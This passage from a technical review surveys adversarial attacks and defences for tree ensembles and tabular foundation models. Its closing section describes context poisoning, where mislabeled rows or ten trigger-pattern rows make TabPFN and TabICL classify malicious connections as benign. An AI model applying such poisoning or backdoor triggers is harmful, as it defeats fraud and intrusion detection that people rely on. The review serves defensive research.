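A solver then finds the closest row that meets all these conditions. Given a budget ε, it either finds a successful change within that budget or proves that none exists. CAA cannot prove this, so its robust recall is only an upper bound. Exact verification, if it finishes, gives the true robust recall for the changes it covers.

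The program can also include some domain constraints, such as Kantchelian and colleagues' example of one-hot inputs, where exactly one category must be active. Linear rules such as those in the botnet data could probably be included too, but the instalment formula in LCLD is not linear. Even without domain constraints, verification gives a useful lower limit on robustness, because if no change within ε alters a row's prediction, no valid change within ε does either. A tester could combine this lower limit with CAA's upper limit to bracket a tree ensemble's true robustness. Nobody seems to have done so on the TabularBench data.

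The main obstacle is computing time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. On their adversarially boosted ensemble, the solver was still running after a day. Chen and colleagues also ran out of time on two large datasets, with ensembles of 100 and 300 trees.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) found that verification time grows steeply with the depth and number of trees. GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while boosted trees were roughly ten times faster to verify than forests. Exact verification is still generally possible for trees of practical size, but not for modern neural networks.

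### What robust splitting gains and costs

Chen and colleagues used the exact method to measure the smallest change that fools each model. The table compares ordinary boosted trees with their robust version. The last column gives the average smallest change to any one feature, so higher is better.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 |
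| Diabetes | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| cod-rna | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 98.0% → 95.9% | 0.031 → 0.037 |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 |

On the image data, robust training makes the smallest change that fools the model almost five times larger, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The tabular results are less impressive. The accuracy gains on breast cancer and diabetes amount to only two patients each, in test sets of 137 and 154 rows. On cod-rna, which has over 270,000 test rows, robust training lowers clean accuracy by 8.5 percentage points and raises the smallest change that fools the model by only 0.02. Clean accuracy also fell by about five points on the HIGGS physics data, which was too large for exact verification.

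The robust cod-rna model was trained with ε = 0.2, but on average a change of 0.054 is enough to make it misclassify an input. Training with a given ε therefore does not guarantee robustness to changes of that size, probably because each split is chosen to withstand an attack on that split alone.

These experiments also show how much a weaker attack can overstate the robustness of trees. On the ordinary handwriting model, an attack that only queries the model needed an average change of 0.168, while the exact method needed 0.064.

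#### A comparison of the methods

Gerlach and colleagues trained the main methods on six datasets and verified them exactly under L∞, without domain constraints. They set each budget so that attacks would flip about 10% of the correct predictions of an ordinary random forest. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

| Model | German Credit | MS Malware | IEEE-CIS fraud | Training time on IEEE-CIS |
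|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 73% / 70% | 58% / 41% | 77% / 10% | 0.3 s |
| GROOT forest | 70% / 69% | 59% / 58% | 77% / 76% | 2.5 s |
| Forest with Chen's robust splits | 74% / 71% | 60% / 57% | 76% / 73% | 2.2 s |
| XGBoost with Chen's robust splits | 73% / 70% | 59% / 46% | 74% / 41% | 3.1 s |
| Provably robust boosting | 73% / 72% | 60% / 60% | 78% / 78% | 2,823 s |

Provably robust boosting does best under attack on all three datasets, but on IEEE-CIS it takes over 1,000 times as long to train as a GROOT forest. TREANT did not finish within 48 hours on any of the three larger datasets, although Gerlach and colleagues had limited them to 10,000 rows. The group recommends GROOT and the robust forest as the most efficient choices. They could not explain why robust XGBoost did so poorly.

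There are reasons to doubt that robustness requires as little loss of accuracy as it appears to here. The attack budgets are tiny, at 0.06 per feature on German Credit and only 0.00015 on IEEE-CIS. The table also reports only accuracy, and the group warns that a model can easily become more robust by mostly predicting the majority class. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would give about 70% accuracy with or without an attack, close to every figure in that column.

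On IEEE-CIS, the budget was supposed to flip about a tenth of the ordinary forest's correct predictions, but the forest in the table loses 87% of them. That forest came from a separate experiment with different settings, so robust training may help much less on this dataset than the gap between 10% and 76% suggests.

On German Credit and two other datasets, ordinary ensembles did nearly as well as the robust ones. The group had chosen their depth, number of trees and other settings partly by verified robustness. Tuning this way is an easy first step for a defender who already uses trees, and it may help because deeper trees were often easier to fool on the more complex datasets.

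### Undefended trees under CAA

The results so far ignore most domain constraints, and TabularBench covers only neural networks. Djilani and colleagues partly address these limitations by running CAA on undefended random forest and XGBoost models on three of the TabularBench datasets. The table compares the tree models' robust recall with the range for the five undefended networks. Brackets give MCC under attack, calculated from the published results and each dataset's class balance.

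| Data | Random forest | XGBoost | Five networks, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 27.5% (−0.05) | 10.3% (−0.22) | 0.0% to 52.6% (−0.32 to 0.14) |
| URL | 48.3% (0.48) | 16.3% (0.21) | 8.3% to 56.9% (0.05 to 0.50) |
| WiDS | 11.0% (0.07) | 35.7% (0.12) | 5.5% to 63.6% (−0.11 to 0.28) |

Neither trees nor networks are clearly more robust. On LCLD and URL, the random forest ranks second, behind STG. On WiDS, both tree models do worse than every network except TabNet. The forest's low recall there is partly due to its decision threshold. Even before the attack, it identifies only 49.3% of the patients who die, although its clean MCC is the highest of the seven models.

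XGBoost has the best clean MCC of the seven models on LCLD and URL, but under attack its recall falls by 58 points on LCLD and 81 points on URL.

#### Why these scores may flatter trees

CAPGD needs gradients, so only the MOEVA half of CAA works on trees. MOEVA searches for altered copies of an input that lower the model's predicted probability, but a tree ensemble gives many copies the same probability, which may make the search less effective.

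LCLD provides direct evidence of this. When Djilani and colleagues tested the random forest on the rows that CAA had made against the neural network VIME, its recall fell to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under direct attack. The forest's true robust recall is therefore at most 6.5%, and its second place on LCLD means little. XGBoost's recall was almost the same on the VIME rows (10.2%) as under direct attack (10.3%). On URL, no transferred rows were more effective than the direct attack against either tree model.

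Testers can attack tree ensembles indirectly by training a network on the same data, attacking it with CAPGD and trying the resulting examples on the trees. Four of the five attacks in AURORA, the 2026 tool from Silva and colleagues, work on trees directly because they need only the model's outputs, but none of them can prove that a row is safe.

Older comparisons had the opposite bias. In 2015, Kantchelian and colleagues found that tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool by every distance measure they tried. They attacked the trees with the exact solver, the strongest possible attack, but used only gradient descent and other approximate searches on their neural network.

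Simonetto and colleagues (2021) used MOEVA to attack both a random forest and a neural network, and the forest withstood the attack far better on LCLD. But even this comparison favours the forest if MOEVA is worse at finding adversarial examples for trees than for networks.

### Passing robustness from a network to trees

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* avoids the gradient problem by doing the adversarial part of the training in a network. The group, at the Swiss university EPFL, learns embeddings (lists of numbers that represent categories) that are hard to exploit, and then trains ordinary trees on them:

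1. They train a network in two alternating phases. One phase updates the embeddings on attacked rows, and the other updates the rest of the network on clean rows. This concentrates the robustness in the embeddings, the only part the trees will receive.
2. They merge embeddings that lie close together into their average. Without this step, a tree could still place a threshold between two almost identical values.
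3. They train a standard random forest or boosted ensemble on the merged embeddings.

The attacker has a budget in money, as in earlier work by Kireev and colleagues. On the IEEE-CIS payment data, for example, a fraudster with 10 dollars can buy a Yahoo email address for 12 cents but cannot afford an EarthLink address, which costs about 50 dollars because it requires an internet subscription. If the method merges the cheap providers into one value, switching between them does not change the trees' predictions. An expensive provider can keep its own value and remain useful for detecting fraud.

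Robustness depends on both how the embeddings are trained and whether they are merged. On BAF, a dataset of bank account applications, boosted stumps with unmerged embeddings had 48.3% accuracy under attack. Merging raised this to 70.9% at the best setting and lowered clean accuracy from 74.9% to 71.6%. Merged random embeddings never reached 50% under attack, and embeddings from ordinary adversarial training reached only 55.1%.

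#### Robust trees against robust networks

The paper also comes closest to a direct comparison between robust trees and robust networks. Each table cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, before and after the defence. The defence is robust embeddings for the trees and full adversarial training for TabNet. LightGBM is a boosted ensemble similar to XGBoost.

| Data and attack budget | Random forest | LightGBM | TabNet |
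|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, 10 dollars | 83.6 / 48.0 → 81.0 / 81.0 | 81.2 / 53.9 → 79.3 / 78.5 | 79.0 / 40.1 → 74.9 / 72.6 |
| BAF, 1 dollar | 72.3 / 42.8 → 65.8 / 65.8 | 74.1 / 49.2 → 68.1 / 67.5 | 75.5 / 48.3 → 70.9 / 70.4 |
| Card transactions, 100 dollars | 78.0 / 55.2 → 73.4 / 66.7 | 83.1 / 69.9 → 79.6 / 72.5 | 83.1 / 70.6 → 72.8 / 72.6 |

The trees clearly do better on IEEE-CIS. On the card transactions, LightGBM and TabNet are equally robust, but LightGBM's clean accuracy is almost seven points higher. TabNet does better on BAF, although embeddings from another network, FT-Transformer, raise LightGBM's score there to 71.4% both with and without an attack.

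This comparison is fairer than the one under CAA because the same gradient-free search attacks both trees and networks. The group also balanced the classes, so always predicting the majority class gives a model no advantage. But TabNet is the only adversarially trained network here, and it was the least reliable of the five in TabularBench.

Robust embeddings also did better than robust splitting. A forest with the robust splits of Chen and colleagues scored 69.0% on IEEE-CIS and 61.3% on BAF, with or without an attack. That method assumes an attacker can change every feature by up to the same amount, whatever the change costs. Learning the embeddings took 9.5 minutes on IEEE-CIS, and training the stumps on them took a few seconds. An earlier method for training provably robust stumps took almost four hours on the same data.

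In several cases, the attack does not lower accuracy, as with the forest, which scores 81.0% on IEEE-CIS with or without it. Perhaps merging has erased nearly everything that the attacker can change within the budget. The results do not include the baseline that ignores the changeable features, so it is unclear how much the embeddings improve on it.

No study seems to compare robustly trained trees and networks under the full domain constraints of a benchmark like TabularBench. The EPFL experiments limit the cost of each change but include no rules that link features. Their method would not be simple to extend to LCLD, because it sorts numerical features into ten ranges, and an equation such as the instalment formula cannot hold exactly between ranges.

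## Adversarial training for tabular foundation models

The networks and tree ensembles discussed so far each learned from a single table. A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained once, mostly on artificial tables. To classify a row from a new table, the user gives the model that row and a set of labelled rows, called the context. The model returns class probabilities in one pass, with no further training. Djilani and colleagues tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, against CAA and tried two ways of making them more robust.

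### From labelled rows to a prediction

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, looked for simple rules that reproduce these models' predictions. TabPFNv2 behaves much like a weighted vote. At one late layer, it weights each context row by its relevance to the new row, and the weights add up to 1. If two charged-off loans have weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and a repaid loan has 0.3, the predicted probability of a charge-off is about 70%. When the group made all the weights equal, average accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the majority class.

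TabICLv2, a later version of TabICL, behaves differently. It turns each row into a vector, and its predictions are close to those of a rule that averages the vectors in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. Across 49 datasets, this rule was 85.4% accurate and the full model was 86.4% accurate.

The prediction for a row x, written h(x | C, θ), depends on both the weights θ and the context C. A defender can change either one, rather than only the weights as in an ordinary network.

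Context size is also a limitation. Djilani and colleagues could use at most 10,000 rows as context, about 1% of the LCLD training data, so they drew several samples and kept the one with the best MCC on validation data. They left out the botnet and malware data because the models accept no more than 500 features.

### Changing the weights

Adversarial fine-tuning uses the usual min-max objective with a fixed context:

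min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(h(x + δ | C, θ), y) ]

The model needs some labelled rows as context and others to train on, so the method repeats these steps in every epoch:

1. Split the labelled rows at random into several parts.
2. Hold out one part and use the rest as context.
3. Attack the held-out rows within a budget of 0.3, keeping the weights frozen.
4. Classify the altered rows and update θ to reduce the loss.
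5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each of the other parts held out.

A new split in each epoch keeps the weights from adapting to one context. The finished model combines the new weights with the original context.

### Changing the context

Adversarial in-context learning (AICL) leaves the weights alone and looks for a better context C′, in which rows may move within the budget but keep their labels:

min over C′ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(h(x + δ | C′, θ), y) ]

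The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose which context rows the method may alter. The others stay clean throughout.
2. Split the current context into five parts, and split a clean copy of it in the same way.
3. Hold out one part and use the other four as context, including any rows altered earlier.
4. Attack the clean copies of the held-out rows chosen in step 1.
5. Put the altered rows into the context in place of their earlier versions, with their original labels.
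6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other parts, then start a new epoch with a new split, for up to 20 epochs.

Each attack starts from the clean copy because a row could otherwise drift a further 0.3 from the original in every epoch.

Suppose an attack lowers the amount of a charged-off loan, and its instalment to match, until TabPFNv2 predicts repayment. AICL adds this altered loan to the context with the label "charge-off". If an applicant later makes a similar change, the vote includes a very similar loan labelled "charge-off". This probably explains much of the method's effect on TabPFNv2, though nobody has checked this by examining the weights.

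AICL never searches directly for context rows that reduce the loss. It inserts whatever rows the attack produces and relies on them to help.

### What each method achieved

The table gives robust recall (%) under CAA with a budget of 0.5. The first column also names the attack used for training.

| Defence | TabPFNv2: LCLD | URL | WiDS | TabICL: LCLD | URL | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
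| Fine-tuning, CAPGD | 12.8 | 31.8 | 25.7 | 4.3 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning, CAA | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| AICL, CAPGD | 14.7 | 25.9 | 42.5 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 50.3 |
| AICL, CAA | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |

AICL with CAA raises robust recall by 21 to 55 percentage points. Fine-tuning barely helps TabPFNv2, and with CAPGD it makes TabICL worse on all three datasets. When both methods use CAPGD, fine-tuning gives TabPFNv2 a higher score than AICL does on the URL dataset, although Djilani and colleagues write that AICL beats fine-tuning in every case.

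Their test of fine-tuning was also mild. The learning rate was one millionth, and the published algorithm updates the weights once per held-out part in each epoch. If fine-tuning used five parts, as AICL did, 20 epochs would give only 100 updates. The AdamW optimiser changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so few weights would move by more than about 0.0001. Even so, fine-tuning with CAPGD cut TabICL's clean recall on WiDS from 75.5% to 54.6%, so the updates affected its predictions. We can't tell from these results what fine-tuning with other settings could achieve.

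### The cost in clean accuracy

AICL with CAA had little effect on clean performance.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy (%) | AUC | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 68.1 → 67.5 | 0.712 → 0.710 | 0.254 → 0.250 |
| LCLD | TabICL | 68.1 → 68.0 | 0.714 → 0.714 | 0.255 → 0.254 |
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 96.4 → 95.3 | 0.992 → 0.989 | 0.928 → 0.906 |
| URL | TabICL | 96.4 → 95.7 | 0.994 → 0.993 | 0.928 → 0.914 |
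| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 85.8 → 85.4 | 0.882 → 0.880 | 0.430 → 0.425 |
| WiDS | TabICL | 83.6 → 81.5 | 0.883 → 0.879 | 0.420 → 0.394 |

Flagging more rows explains little of the gain in robust recall here, though it often explained such gains in TabularBench. On LCLD, TabPFNv2's clean recall went from 60.1% to 60.8%, and the share of good customers it rejects rose only from about 30% to 31%. On URL, the share of legitimate addresses it blocks rose from about 4.0% to 5.6%. This changes accuracy little but produces about 40% more false alarms, which could matter for a filter that sees mostly legitimate addresses.

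Computing time is a larger drawback. AICL with CAPGD took about two hours for TabPFNv2 on LCLD and over five and a half hours on WiDS, almost the same as fine-tuning. The published timings don't cover AICL with CAA, which probably takes longer because CAA includes a genetic search.

### Robust to one attack only

The choice of training attack matters far more than the clean scores alone would indicate. The next table shows the robust recall of models whose context was hardened with CAPGD.

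| Data | Model | Under CAPGD | Under CAA | No defence, under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 42.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| LCLD | TabICL | 47.1% | 20.8% | 10.2% |
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 94.7% | 25.9% | 25.2% |
| URL | TabICL | 95.8% | 31.0% | 20.2% |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 63.7% | 42.5% | 30.8% |
| WiDS | TabICL | 55.5% | 50.3% | 30.5% |

On URL, CAPGD fools the hardened TabPFNv2 on only about 1% of phishing addresses. When the genetic search MOEVA follows, robust recall drops to 25.9%, almost the same as without any defence. The new context made the weak points harder for a gradient attack to find but did not remove them.

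TabICL's gradients were a poor guide for attacks even before adversarial training. On URL, CAPGD run directly against the undefended model leaves it with a robust recall of 82.9%, but adversarial examples made against RLN leave it with only 17.5%. Almost all of those examples also came from CAPGD, because CAPGD alone nearly matches the full attack on RLN, so the same attack does much better against TabICL when it follows another model's gradients.

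CAA is not the strongest possible attack either. TabICL's 17.5% on the RLN addresses is lower than its 20.2% under direct CAA. When MOEVA ran for 200 generations instead of 50, the robust recall of both undefended models on URL fell by more than half. The standard setting is 100 generations, and Djilani and colleagues varied this number only for undefended models, so the 69.4% and 75.6% after hardening could also fall under a longer search.

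### Attacks that transfer

An attacker can build a substitute for a foundation model just by loading its public weights and supplying some labelled rows. The table shows robust recall when the attacker has a random tenth of the target's context, a separate sample from the same training data, or the exact context.

| Data | Target | Tenth of the context | Separate sample | Exact context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
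| LCLD | TabPFNv2 | 46.0% | 32.6% | 9.2% |
| LCLD | TabICL | 43.4% | 27.9% | 10.1% |
| URL | TabPFNv2 | 62.2% | not tested | 25.4% |
| URL | TabICL | 53.5% | not tested | 20.3% |
| WiDS | TabPFNv2 | 36.9% | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| WiDS | TabICL | 50.4% | 40.3% | 30.5% |

Keeping the context secret helps on LCLD and URL but hardly protects TabPFNv2 on WiDS. Results vary between runs, with standard deviations of up to 12.5 points. The protection on LCLD disappears if the attacker uses a different kind of substitute model. Loans altered to fool VIME leave TabPFNv2 with 9.9% and TabICL with 8.8%, about the same as a direct attack.

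Attackers can also use foundation models as substitutes when attacking other models. On WiDS, rows made against TabICL cut XGBoost's recall from 80.4% to 56.7%, and rows made against TabPFNv2 cut it to 57.3%. No other substitute in the comparison lowered recall as much. On LCLD, though, XGBoost kept 32.7% recall on rows made against TabPFNv2, far more than on rows made against VIME.

All these targets were undefended. Attacking the hardened contexts with rows from other models would be a simple extra test, and the behaviour of TabICL's gradients suggests it is worth doing.

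### Against adversarially trained networks

By robust recall alone, at least one adversarially trained specialised network beats both foundation models with AICL on each of LCLD, URL and WiDS. On LCLD, for example, TabTransformer reaches 69.9%. The next table, calculated from the published results, uses the measures from the earlier sections that also count false alarms. The URL column gives the average of robust recall and the share of legitimate addresses let through.

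| Model | LCLD, MCC under attack | URL, average | WiDS, MCC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, no defence | −0.19 | 61% | 0.15 |
| TabPFNv2, AICL with CAA | 0.09 | 82% | 0.29 |
| TabICL, no defence | −0.18 | 58% | 0.11 |
| TabICL, AICL with CAA | 0.08 | 85% | 0.26 |
| Best adversarially trained network, real rows only | 0.20 | 84% | 0.30 |

On URL, TabICL matches STG, the best network. STG catches more altered phishing addresses but blocks about 22% of legitimate ones, while TabICL blocks about 6%, so most users would probably prefer TabICL. TabPFNv2 nearly matches the best networks on WiDS. Both foundation models are well behind on LCLD.

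With AICL, the foundation models are also more robust than the specialised networks on HELOC, a homeowner credit dataset on which those networks did badly. AICL raises robust recall there from 0.3% to 35.4% for TabPFNv2 and from 10.9% to 40.8% for TabICL, while the best working specialised network reaches 24.5%. This supports the claim by Djilani and colleagues that AICL is more consistent across datasets.

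However, the foundation models and the networks did not receive the same training. AICL exposed the foundation models to CAA with a budget of 0.3, nearly the same attack as in the test, while the networks most likely trained on plain PGD with a far smaller budget. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which kind of model is easier to make robust. A fair comparison would train the networks on CAA examples too.

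### What the convergence proof shows

Djilani and colleagues prove that AICL converges if five assumptions hold:

- The changes to the context stay within a bounded set.
- The validation rows and the test rows come from the same distribution.
- The loss under attack on the validation rows changes smoothly with the context.
- Replacing a context row with its attacked version lowers this loss on average, by at least a constant times the squared size of the change.
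- The step sizes shrink at a set rate, in proportion to 1/(1 + t)^α at step t, with α above 0.5 and at most 1.

The context then changes less with each step, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the context goes to zero.

The proof relies most on its fourth assumption, that attacked rows improve the context, but whether they do is the main question about AICL. The group suggests that a user could enforce this assumption by checking the loss after each replacement and trying a smaller change if the loss has not fallen, but the published algorithm does not include this check. The group also acknowledges that the smoothness assumption may fail, because TabPFNv2 was sometimes numerically unstable.

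The last assumption doesn't fit the algorithm well, because CAPGD shrinks its steps only within a single attack. The next attack starts again from the clean row with large steps.

Convergence would not imply robustness even if all five assumptions held. A zero gradient means that small changes to the context no longer reduce the loss noticeably, but the loss could still be high. The proof also concerns the worst permitted change to each row, while the algorithm can only use the changes its attack finds. This difference can be large, as the CAPGD context for URL shows.

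### Newer models and corrupted contexts

Newer foundation models remain easy to fool, at least when attacks don't have to satisfy domain constraints. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two network traffic datasets. They trained a small network to imitate each model's outputs, ran a PGD-style attack on the imitation and tested the altered rows on the original model. As a control, they added random noise within the same perturbation limit.

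On one dataset, when each feature could move by up to 0.3 standard deviations, the attack changed 54 percentage points more of TabPFN-2.5's correct predictions than random noise did. XGBoost's largest gap on that dataset was 52 points. The noise comparison matters most for TabICL on the other dataset, where noise at the largest budget changed its correct predictions almost as often as the attack did. Its high failure rate therefore reflects general fragility more than the attack's strength. The altered rows did not have to represent possible traffic, so these figures are not comparable with those under CAA.

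AICL assumes that nobody else can tamper with the context. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) measures the effect of such tampering. Across 30 datasets, replacing one of up to 2,400 context rows with a mislabeled copy of the target row reversed on average 53% of TabICLv2's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's. Three mislabeled copies reversed nearly all of them, while copies with the correct label reversed almost none. Random forests trained on the same corrupted rows were at least as vulnerable, but the change affects a foundation model immediately, and the attacker can delete the row afterwards.

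An attacker does not need to know the target row in advance. Nassiri and colleagues put 10 rows with a distinctive pattern and a "benign" label into a context of 2,000 rows. On the first traffic dataset, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of malicious connections with the pattern as benign, and TabICL classified over 99% as benign, while clean accuracy hardly changed.

The same sensitivity to individual context rows probably helps AICL work, so a defender who relies on AICL needs to control who can write to the context and keep a clean copy of it.

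Adversarial training against corrupted contexts may be possible. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports that it worked on small transformers that learn linear regression from examples. Longer contexts helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker could alter a fixed share of them.

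### Building robustness into pretraining

Fine-tuning and AICL must both be repeated for each new table. A developer could instead make the model robust once, during pretraining, so that every user benefits.

Several recent papers use the word "robust" for a different goal. Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, continue the training of TabPFNv2 with an adversary that picks the kinds of artificial table on which the model does badly. The adversary maximises

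(the model's loss) − (the lowest loss among other models, such as XGBoost, on the same table)

Without the second term, it would choose tables of random noise, which no model can predict. About 90,000 extra tables raised the average normalised AUC from 0.748 to 0.817 on one benchmark and from 0.903 to 0.930 on another. A closely related method, *RAD-TFM* (2026), gains up to 10.8 percentage points over the strongest baseline. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) adds data shifts and misleading shortcuts to the artificial tables. All three aim to improve predictions on unfamiliar tables, but a model that improves at this can still be easy to fool with an altered row.

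The best argument for pretraining against evasion is theoretical. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a simplified transformer that trains on many tasks with attacked query rows and clean contexts. In each task, the two classes scatter around mirror-image averages μ and −μ, with a covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread. The best ordinary classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ, and the best robust one by

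(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose two independent features both have an average of 1, with variances of 1 and 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 100, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the second feature. Against an attacker with an L2 budget of about 1.1, τ is 1 and the robust weights are 0.5 and 0.99, so the attacker can no longer win by changing the second feature alone.

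Kumano proves that a deep enough transformer can learn to apply the robust rule to tasks it has never seen, using only clean context rows. The transformer's error approaches the lowest possible error under attack as the number of pretraining tasks and context rows grows. A transformer with standard pretraining can't match this even with unlimited data. However, the robust transformer can be less accurate on clean data, and it needs more context rows.

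That last requirement could be a problem for models limited to 10,000 rows. The proof also covers only transformers with linear attention, Gaussian data and an attacker who can change every feature. Real tables have categorical features, features an attacker can't change, and rules such as the instalment formula. No published work seems to have pretrained a full tabular foundation model against evasion attacks that respect these constraints.
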